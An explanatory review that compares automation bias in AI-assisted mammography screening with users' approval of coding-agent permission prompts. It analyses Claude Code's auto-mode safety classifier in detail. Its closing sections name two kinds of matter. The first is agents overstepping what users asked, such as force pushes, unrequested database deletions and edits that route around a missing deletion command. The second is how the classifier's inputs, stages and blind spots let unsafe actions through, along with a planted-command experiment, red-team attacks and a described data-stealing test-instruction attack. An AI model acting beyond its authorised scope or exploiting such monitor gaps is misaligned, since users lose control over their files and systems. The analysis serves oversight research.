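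The experiments that found a benefit also have limits. Half of the mammograms that Gommers and colleagues used showed cancer, and in an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe warned that readers miss a larger share of cases as disease becomes rarer. Taib and colleagues included far more AI errors than a screening reader would encounter, and their readers had little experience with AI. Neither experiment can show how many more or fewer cancers a screening programme would detect. Trials in live screening address that question.

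### Explanations, confidence scores and warnings

In medical imaging, the usual way to explain an AI's suggestion is a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image influenced the result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment, led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's grades by one step. When radiologists saw the AI's grade first, they followed 36.1% of the wrong grades without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When they made their own judgement first, the figures were 33.9% and 17.2%.

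The heatmap session always came last, so the radiologists may have learned to distrust the AI by then. The researchers had also changed the grades by hand. If the heatmaps still showed what the software had responded to, the radiologists could have spotted a false grade because it didn't match the heatmap. When an AI makes a real mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may make the mistake more convincing.

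Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to see heatmaps or not, and found no significant benefit from them. Adding a chart of the features behind each suggestion, such as the shape and margin of a lump, made no significant difference either. The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of cases but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, two groups of radiologists judged 50 chest X-rays with help from AI, and only one group saw explanations of its output. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain came from fewer false alarms, which people can inspect and reject.

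A very small experiment gives some support for showing confidence scores. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports that a heatmap combined with the AI's level of certainty raised four readers' accuracy by 2.8%, while a heatmap alone did not help. Readers' willingness to change a diagnosis depended most on the stated certainty, so an AI that is confident and wrong could be especially misleading.

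Researchers at the RSNA meeting in late 2026 proposed displaying uncertainty to reduce automation bias. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 93% for their system, but that figure does not measure whether readers who see the uncertainty become better at catching the AI's mistakes.

General warnings have had little effect. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed one group of radiologists a video about AI's pitfalls, another a video about its strengths, and a third a video covering both. A fourth group saw no video. The groups' errors did not differ significantly. Similarly, in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, the type of introductory tutorial did not significantly change how radiologists assessed lung scans.

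Dratsch suggested in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that people may resist automation bias better if they feel accountable for their own decisions. The chest X-ray experiment suggests that the form of accountability matters. When radiologists believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, they followed more of its false alarms than when they believed it would be deleted (86.0% compared with 80.5%). Radiologists may feel that overruling a recorded warning is risky, because if the warning was correct, they will look worse than if they had never been warned.

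In the same experiment, radiologists missed fewer cancers when the AI drew boxes around suspicious areas, even though it drew no boxes on the cancers it had labelled normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left radiologists more attention for these cancers. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may also have helped.

Working conditions may matter as much as the display. In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts relied more on AI under time pressure, while professional experience seemed to reduce their reliance.

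Taib and colleagues recommend adjusting the AI to miss fewer cancers, even if it raises more false alarms, because readers may dismiss those. They also warn against adding more marks, because readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. Their advice assumes that readers can reject false alarms, which the less experienced readers in the aneurysm study often failed to do.

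## When the AI's opinion reaches the reader

In laboratory studies, radiologists who could see an AI system's marks missed more of the cancers that the system had missed. A screening programme might weaken this influence by showing the AI's opinion only after the radiologist has searched the image unaided. Three large studies in working programmes presented the AI's opinion at different points in the reading process.

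| Study | What radiologists saw before deciding | What they saw later |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Stockholm | Nothing from the AI | Scores and marks, if the case went to a consensus discussion |
| PRAIM, Germany | A "normal" tag on the least suspicious cases | An alert, if they cleared a highly suspicious case |
| MASAI, southern Sweden | A risk score for every case | Marks on the more suspicious cases, at the end of the reading |

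None of the studies randomly assigned radiologists to see the same AI opinion either early or late. The studies differed in their systems, thresholds and decision rules as well as timing, so a better result in one does not show that its timing was better.

### An independent AI reader in Stockholm

In ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women at one hospital, two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram without seeing one another's decisions (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists who could see the AI's score and marks discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman.

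Because every mammogram had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found. Two radiologists would have found 250 cancers, and one radiologist with the AI would have found 261, with 21% more consensus discussions but 4% fewer recalls than the two radiologists. All three readers together found 269 cancers, 19 more than the two radiologists alone, with 1,898 more discussions and 87 more recalls.

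*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, covers 54,991 women and groups the cases by who flagged them. The last column of the table shows the number of cancers divided by the number of flagged cases, including those dismissed in discussion.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
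|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) | 9.7 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 28.3 |

The discussions were three times as likely to lead to a recall when only one radiologist had flagged the case as when only the AI had. The AI's flags still led to about twice as many cancers being found (19 compared with 9), although with so few cancers the difference could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer for cases that two readers flagged. The groups recalled more women when both readers were radiologists, but flags from the AI and one radiologist led to nearly seven times as many cancers being found.

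Correlated errors can explain why agreement between two radiologists was such weak evidence. Radiologists have similar training and may find the same harmless features suspicious, so a second radiologist's flag adds less evidence than it seems to. The AI's errors are probably less like theirs. When the AI did not flag a case that both radiologists had flagged, that was also a sign that the woman was healthy, but the groups seem to have given it little weight.

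### Whether the groups were too sceptical

The groups apparently discounted the better signal, the AI's flag, but the high share of cancers among the AI-flagged women they recalled does not prove it. If 5 of every 100 AI flags looked alarming on inspection and the other 95 were plainly harmless, a group that recalled only those 5 women would find cancer in a high share of them and miss no cancers. Whether the Stockholm groups were too strict depends on how many of the 1,800 AI-flagged women they dismissed had cancer.

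The yield per flag has a related weakness, because the researchers could count a cancer only if the group recalled the woman. The groups dismissed 95% of the flags raised only by the AI and 86% of those raised only by one radiologist, so the count may have missed more cancers among the AI's flags.

Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the groups were "nudged towards a negative decision" because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. When a lone radiologist raised the flag, only one colleague had cleared the woman. The comparison therefore mixes distrust of the AI with deference to an additional human opinion. The researchers also accept that the AI may respond to signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

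Hiding the source of each flag from the group would help separate these explanations. In ScreenTrustCAD, the groups could see the AI's results in every discussion, so the study cannot show what they would have decided if they had first examined the images without those results.

Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow the women for 23 months and look for interval cancers among the dismissed cases, but AuntMinnie reported in 2025 that this analysis was still to come. The analysis could show how often a dismissal was wrong, but not which pair of readers leaves the fewest interval cancers, because every woman flagged by any of the three readers went to a discussion.

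### Dismissed alarms in London

The London study by Warren and colleagues, in which new pairs of readers arbitrated old cases, already has 39 months of follow-up. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the 136 interval cancers, which screening had originally missed, while the two original human readers had flagged 15.4%. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%, so the arbitrators had removed most of the AI's lead.

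In total, the arbitrators dismissed the AI's flags for 93 women who had cancer. In 80 of these cases, the original screening had also missed the cancer, and doctors found it between screens or at the next one. But experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of them the AI had not marked that location. In those cases, an arbitrator who judged the marked spot harmless was right about that spot.

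The arbitrators also dismissed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. Of the roughly 2,400 alarms they dismissed in total, 48 are known to have included a correctly marked cancer. Trusting the AI more, by recalling all of these women, would have meant about 50 recalls for each such cancer, and further tests might still not have confirmed the cancer that early.

Earlier mammograms may have influenced the arbitrators. They had one for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm. The AI did not use earlier images, and a spot that had not changed since the previous screen may have reassured the arbitrators. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers called the AI unreliable on cases with earlier images.

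### An alert after a clearance in Germany

In PRAIM, radiologists formed their own opinion before the AI flagged any disagreement with it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either found it suspicious, they discussed it with at least one senior colleague.

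The radiologists could use their ordinary software or a viewer with AI support. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer. The viewer at first showed no mark on the most suspicious mammograms, about 1.5% of the total. If the radiologist judged such a mammogram unsuspicious, the viewer displayed an alert, outlined the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

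The AI system rated 3,959 mammograms in the AI group as suspicious enough for an alert. Radiologists had already judged some of these suspicious, so they saw the alert for the other 2,233. They accepted 1,077 alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one diagnosis for every 11 alerts shown. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

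German radiologists accepted nearly half of the alerts, while the Stockholm groups recalled fewer than one in 20 of the women whom only the AI had flagged. This gap does not show that the Germans trusted AI more, because the Stockholm system flagged about 5.5% of mammograms and its average flag therefore rested on weaker evidence than the average German alert. Accepting an alert also had a smaller consequence than a recall, since it only sent the woman's case to a discussion.

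The 204 cancers are an upper limit on what the alert added. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but that is true only where the other radiologist had also cleared the mammogram. If the other radiologist had found it suspicious, the case would have gone to a discussion without the alert.

Readers spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms with an alert, 30 seconds on those with neither an alert nor a tag, and 16 seconds on those with a "normal" tag. But alerts were rare enough that the extra time added little to the total workload.

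### How far the German comparison can be trusted

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (margin of error 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see the "normal" tags before choosing which viewer to use for each mammogram. Some read the tagged cases in the AI viewer and then switched to their ordinary software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function they used for suspicious images. This moved women with cancer into the comparison group.

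The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to women whose mammograms could plausibly have ended up in either group, given the AI's rating and the pair of radiologists. The AI group had more recalls than the comparison group before the correction (44.5 and 38.4 per 1,000 women), but slightly fewer after it (37.4 and 38.3). The conclusion that AI found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the correction.

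More than half of the adjusted increase in detection was in DCIS. The rate of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Follow-up is needed to learn how many of the extra cases would have become dangerous, and what happened to the women in the 1,156 cases where a radiologist rejected the alert.

The "normal" tag worked in the opposite direction from the alert, reassuring radiologists before they had looked. The raw counts don't support Eisemann and colleagues' suggestion that the tag could put automation bias to good use by discouraging needless recalls. Among women with a "normal" tag, the recall rate was 12.3 per 1,000 in the AI group and 10.8 in the comparison group.

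Radiologists also found fewer cancers among the tagged women in the AI group, 20 in 154,891 compared with 25 in 107,164. The early reassurance may have made them overlook a few, as in the laboratory, but the difference could also come from different mixes of radiologists and sites. Even if the tag caused all of it, radiologists would have missed about 0.1 more cancers per 1,000 tagged women, while the alert helped them find as many as 0.8 more per 1,000 women in the AI group.

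PRAIM cannot show that a late alert works better than a mark visible from the start, because no radiologist in the study saw the same marks early. It also cannot rule out that radiologists searched less carefully because they expected an alert to catch their mistakes. But asking for a decision before showing the alert has the advantage of recording what the radiologist would have done without the alert. The programme can then count how often the AI changed a decision and how often the change led to finding a cancer.

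### An early score and late marks in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms received each score. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. As is usual in the region, the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

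In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, radiologists saw the AI's score in the list of cases and again beside the image. They then read the mammogram without marks. If the score was 8 or higher, they could then turn on marks showing suspicious areas. They were also told to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

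A radiologist who saw a low score knew that cancer was unlikely and that nobody else would read the mammogram. Cancer was much more common than usual among mammograms that scored 10. In earlier studies of the same system, 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening found had that score. At the rate found in MASAI's comparison group, 5 cancers per 1,000 women, that would mean about 44 per 1,000 in the top-scoring tenth and fewer than 1 per 1,000 in the rest. Since people miss more targets when targets are rare, concentrating the cancers in one list could itself help radiologists find them. It could also make radiologists less alert when reading the other 90% of mammograms.

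The AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings in the interim analysis of 80,033 women and 44.2% fewer in the full trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the comparison group, with almost identical false-alarm rates. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were DCIS, with no increase in low-grade DCIS.

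### What MASAI's higher sensitivity means

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%, with a margin of error from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, which was the trial's aim, but does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

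The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group. Sensitivity is therefore 338 out of 420 known cancers with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers that screening found, rather than the 11 fewer that appeared afterwards.

Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of women with cancer, but doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Without AI, many of these extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screen, and some might never have caused harm. It is reassuring that few of them were low-grade DCIS, but the gain in sensitivity doesn't measure how many dangerous cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years.

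MASAI gives stronger evidence than PRAIM that its whole procedure finds more cancers, because the radiologists could not choose which women had AI support. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. But the AI group differed from the comparison group in the number of readers, the visible score, the late marks and the instruction to recall the top 1%, so the trial cannot separate the effects of these differences. A test of when to show the marks would keep the score and the routing the same for everyone and show the marks from the start in a random selection of cases.

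### Simulating helpful and harmful reactions

Researchers in Australia estimated how much radiologists' reactions to AI could matter in different arrangements. They used records of 149,105 screenings in the state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a third settles disagreements. The table shows the results assuming no radiologist changes a decision because of the AI. They counted interval cancers as misses.

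| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists and an arbitrator | 79.8% | 96.0% |
| AI replaces one of the two radiologists | 82.3% | 96.3% |
| AI alone decides the clearest cases | 81.7% | 96.6% |
| AI sends 90% of cases to a single radiologist | 77.2% | 95.7% |

The researchers then let radiologists switch to the AI's opinion in up to half of the cases where they disagreed with it. They switched only when the AI was right in the helpful version, and only when it was wrong in the harmful version. In a neutral version, which represented automation bias, they switched whether or not the AI was right.

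Radiologists' reactions to the AI's opinion mattered most when AI sent cases to one or two radiologists, as in MASAI, because every radiologist could see that opinion. Helpful reactions raised sensitivity to about 83%, while harmful ones lowered it to about 73%. Reactions had less influence when AI replaced a reader, because only the arbitrator saw its opinion. With neutral or harmful reactions, sensitivity fell below that of ordinary double reading only once arbitrators changed their decisions in roughly 30% of disagreements.

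Neutral reactions did little damage in the arrangement that resembles MASAI. They improved the results for a single radiologist working with AI support, because this AI was more accurate than the average radiologist. On average, automation bias does harm only if the person would have done better alone, or if copying the AI removes a useful independent opinion. Copying does more harm in arbitration, because the Victorian arbitrators recalled 97.5% of the women with cancer whose cases reached them, while the AI alone caught 75% of all cancers.

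The result for replacing a reader is probably too optimistic, because the simulation assumed that arbitrators would be as good at recognising cancers that only the AI had flagged as they are at recognising others. In the London study, arbitration kept only about a quarter of the interval cancers that the first reader or the AI had flagged, and the Stockholm groups recalled very few women whom only the AI had flagged.

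In the simulation, sending 90% of cases to a single radiologist lowered sensitivity when no radiologist reacted to the AI. MASAI also sent 90% of cases to a single radiologist, yet it found more cancers. If the Victorian figures apply to Sweden, the gain must have come from radiologists making good use of the scores and marks, or from the instruction to recall the highest-risk women. The simulated radiologists always decided first and then considered changing their decision, so the simulation can't separate the effect of seeing a score at the start from that of seeing marks at the end.

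## Approval prompts in Claude Code

In the screening studies, AI advised the readers or took over some of their readings, but people still made most of the decisions. Claude Code's auto mode goes further, because its classifier makes most of the approval decisions that users previously made. Anthropic has published figures on how users answered the earlier approval prompts. It also planted a dangerous command in the work of 1,053 people, so we can compare people's misses with the classifier's.

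### From prompts to a classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the earlier default, under which the agent asked for approval before every file edit and shell command. Users who found this too slow had two main alternatives: running the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, or turning off the prompts with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its own use, but users had to configure the sandbox for each new capability.

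Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a middle way. According to Anthropic's engineering post from that month, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users were accepting 93% of prompts and over time stopped paying close attention to what they approved. The company calls this approval fatigue.

In auto mode, the classifier checks most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, because users can review and undo edits with version control, software that records each change. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

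Auto mode was optional at first. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on four plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and later versions extended this to all plans.

### What the classifier receives

The agent often explains why it wants to run a command, but the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (its commands and other operations). Anthropic removes the agent's own text so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. In more recent versions, the classifier also receives the project's file of standing instructions and, before a command that would discard unsaved changes to the code, information on whether any such changes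 exist (Anthropic).

In double-reading terms, the classifier is informed of the agent's decision but blinded to its reasons. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when it also received the agent's explanations and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A person answering a prompt is not shielded from the agent's explanations, which are on the same screen.

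If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier cannot determine without the tool results whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding. The program blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so false alarms fall and misses rise, as they do under the same rule in screening. On 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, the share of harmless actions blocked fell from 8.5% after the first stage to 0.4% after the second. The share of dangerous actions allowed rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, of which the classifier allowed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

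In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes. The agent took this as a reason for a force push, which overwrites the history of the shared code. The classifier accepted the request as consent, although the user had not mentioned a force push.

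### How users answered the prompts

By August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. When the agent presented a plan instead, they rejected 39%.

An approval rate of 97% does not show that people are careless. First readers in England clear about 95% of women, and they catch most of the cancers that screening finds. If one command in 200 were dangerous, a user who refused exactly the dangerous ones would approve 99.5%, and so would a user who refused one in 200 at random. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because users may have become less attentive or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands.

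Users refused plans 13 times as often as single actions, so they evidently read many of the plans. But a user who rejects a plan may only want a different approach. The 39% refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how many faulty plans people catch. Measuring that would require studies in which people review plans with known errors.

Settings files give better evidence that users had tired of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that always allowed some kind of shell command. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Allowing Python is nearly as permissive as allowing everything, because the agent can write and run a script that deletes files. At some point, 62% of users had turned off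 the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. Auto mode ignores the broadest always-allow rules because they would let commands skip the classifier.

People also hand over more decisions as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which new users let the agent work without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. A user who is watching can stop a task that is going wrong, but can't react in time to stop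 a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than the others. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, so this does not show that awareness makes people careless.

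In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' permission decisions depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, and how well they knew the agent. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a program shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

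Some prompts are also hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking prompt to run "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often a prompt prevented damage.

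### One dangerous command per session

Measuring how many dangerous commands people catch requires knowing which commands are dangerous, so Anthropic planted some, as researchers had done with mammograms. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 testers, who were told they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

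The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers therefore missed 86% of the commands, compared with the 30% of planted cancers that radiologists missed during their ordinary work in the American hospital study.

The catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. English mammogram readers showed no measurable loss of sensitivity over 200 cases. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers in each group, but if the rate never exceeded 17%, the overall average implies that at most about 300 met the command after 50 prompts. About 15 of them would have caught it. With that many testers, a fall from 17% to 5% is unlikely to be due to chance.

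The fall is not enough evidence that fatigue was the cause, because Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous prompt. Testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often than those who read each one. The late group would then have contained a larger share of people who had never paid attention, and the rate would have fallen even if no individual tester had become less careful. In the mammography trial, random reading orders helped rule out such explanations.

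Other features of the experiment may have reduced the number of catches. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. A tester who knew the environment existed only for the study could reasonably have thought that deleting everything in it would do no harm. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than they would be at home.

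Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the product that includes the classifier, and it reports that business users in auto mode complete about 25% more sets of code changes. It has not published how it chose the dangerous commands. If it drew them from the kinds of action the classifier is explicitly instructed to block, the classifier had an advantage. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant prompts do not lead to safe behaviour. But he pointed out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

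None of these objections makes it likely that attentive review was common among the testers. To match the classifier on these commands, people would have had to catch more than six times as many as they did.

Anthropic also did not report how often the testers refused safe commands. Suppose they refused 3%, as users do in practice. On the bell-curve assumption, their average suspicion would then be only about 0.8 standard deviations higher for dangerous commands than for safe ones. The difference is 2.5 for a reader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. To catch half of the dangerous commands by lowering their threshold for refusal, the testers would have to refuse more than one safe command in five.

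The bell-curve model may not fit, however, because it works only if people judge every command. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading has no suspicion score. If everyone who read the dangerous command recognised it, and everyone else approved it, only about 14% of testers read it. A warning to be more suspicious would have little effect on the rest.

### A person's check on top of the classifier's

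Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier had allowed. These two figures and the totals are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the classifier is the first reader and the person is the second, the person adds only what they catch among the 116 commands the classifier allowed. The testers caught 6 of these, or 5.2%. Stopping every command that either the classifier blocked or a tester rejected would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

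The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier caught (14.6%), a higher rate than for the 116 it missed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, and the testers and classifier together would have caught about 90.5% of all the commands. The formula for two checks gives a correlation of about 0.09 between their misses. That is more than half of 0.14, the highest correlation possible with miss rates as different as 11% and 86%, which would have occurred if the testers had refused none of the 116.

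The testers and the classifier did not see each other's decisions, so copying cannot explain the correlation. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise, as faint cancers are for two radiologists. The margin of error around 5.2% runs from about 2% to 11%, which is below 14.6%, but it assumes that the 116 misses are independent. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If it repeated a small set, a few unusual commands could have produced most of the classifier's misses.

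The person's low catch rate is a bigger problem than correlated misses. Even if the misses were independent, a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands would add only 1.5 percentage points to a classifier that catches 89%. Under the same assumption, a person who catches 80% would add nearly 9 points, for a total of about 98%.

The order of the checks doesn't change the combined total, but it changes which check appears worth having. A classifier added to the testers' decisions would have caught 800 of the 910 commands they approved, raising the share caught from 13.6% to 89.6%.

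The rule for disagreements matters far more. If the testers could have overruled every block, the program would have stopped only the 137 commands (13.0%) that the testers also refused. Auto mode gives users some of this power, because they can look at a list of recently blocked actions and approve them. Users would probably refuse more than the testers did, because a block is a warning and the testers had none. Radiologists who saw a colleague's alarm were more likely to agree with it.

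### Commands that are harder to judge

The classifier's 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands. Many real mistakes depend on what the user wanted, and independent researchers found that the classifier does much worse on those.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer system or deleting stale files. For each task, they defined in advance which jobs or files the agent was allowed to touch. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%). Of those 115, 51 never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project folder. For example, when the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, the agent edited the list of files directly. The classifier let through 70% of the unsafe actions it did receive. Ji and colleagues stress that their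 result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tasks with newer models. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (46%) and 19 of 52 that stayed within it (37%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

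The main cause was missing information. Across the three coding agents tested, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. One user, for example, asked an agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to delete only the user's own. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted scope and resubmitted the same actions, the Claude Code classifier's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its false blocks from 42% to 2%.

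A user usually knows whose files a command would affect and the classifier doesn't, so the two should miss different commands. Anthropic's experiment was unlikely to show this advantage, because the testers were not working on their own projects and the commands were dangerous whatever the user wanted. In real work, a user might catch more than 5.2% of the dangerous commands that the classifier allows, but only if the prompt gets their attention.

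A study of people outside the software industry suggests that it can. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 participants approve or refuse each of an assistant's 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, so they were telling the two kinds apart.

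The conditions were much easier than in the coding experiment. Participants saw only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, including any amount of money or recipient. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, while the testers in the coding experiment saw one dangerous command in a whole session. People miss more targets when targets are rare. Some of the approvals may also not have been mistakes, because participants could have decided they liked the idea. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do.

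The classifier has also been tested against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another commissioned test, none of 720 attempts to hijack three of Anthropic's models through hostile content succeeded in auto mode. Willison described an attack that he thought no version of auto mode could stop. In it, the instructions for running a project's tests tell the agent to first download a helper program, which steals the user's data. A person approving the command would also have difficulty stopping the attack, because the command looks routine.

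### Harm in live sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions for review, and the account holders had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a working company's database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

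This comparison avoids the main weakness of the experiment, because the users were working on their own projects. But users chose their own mode, and those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Some of them had probably also written broad rules that let commands run without a prompt, so harm in their sessions would not show that a person had looked at a command and misjudged it.

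The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. If they flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 27 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, for example, serious unrequested harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.65 per 1,000 sessions compared with 0.63. The flagging rates may instead have been nearly equal, which would mean auto mode had a real advantage, but the published figures are not enough to tell.
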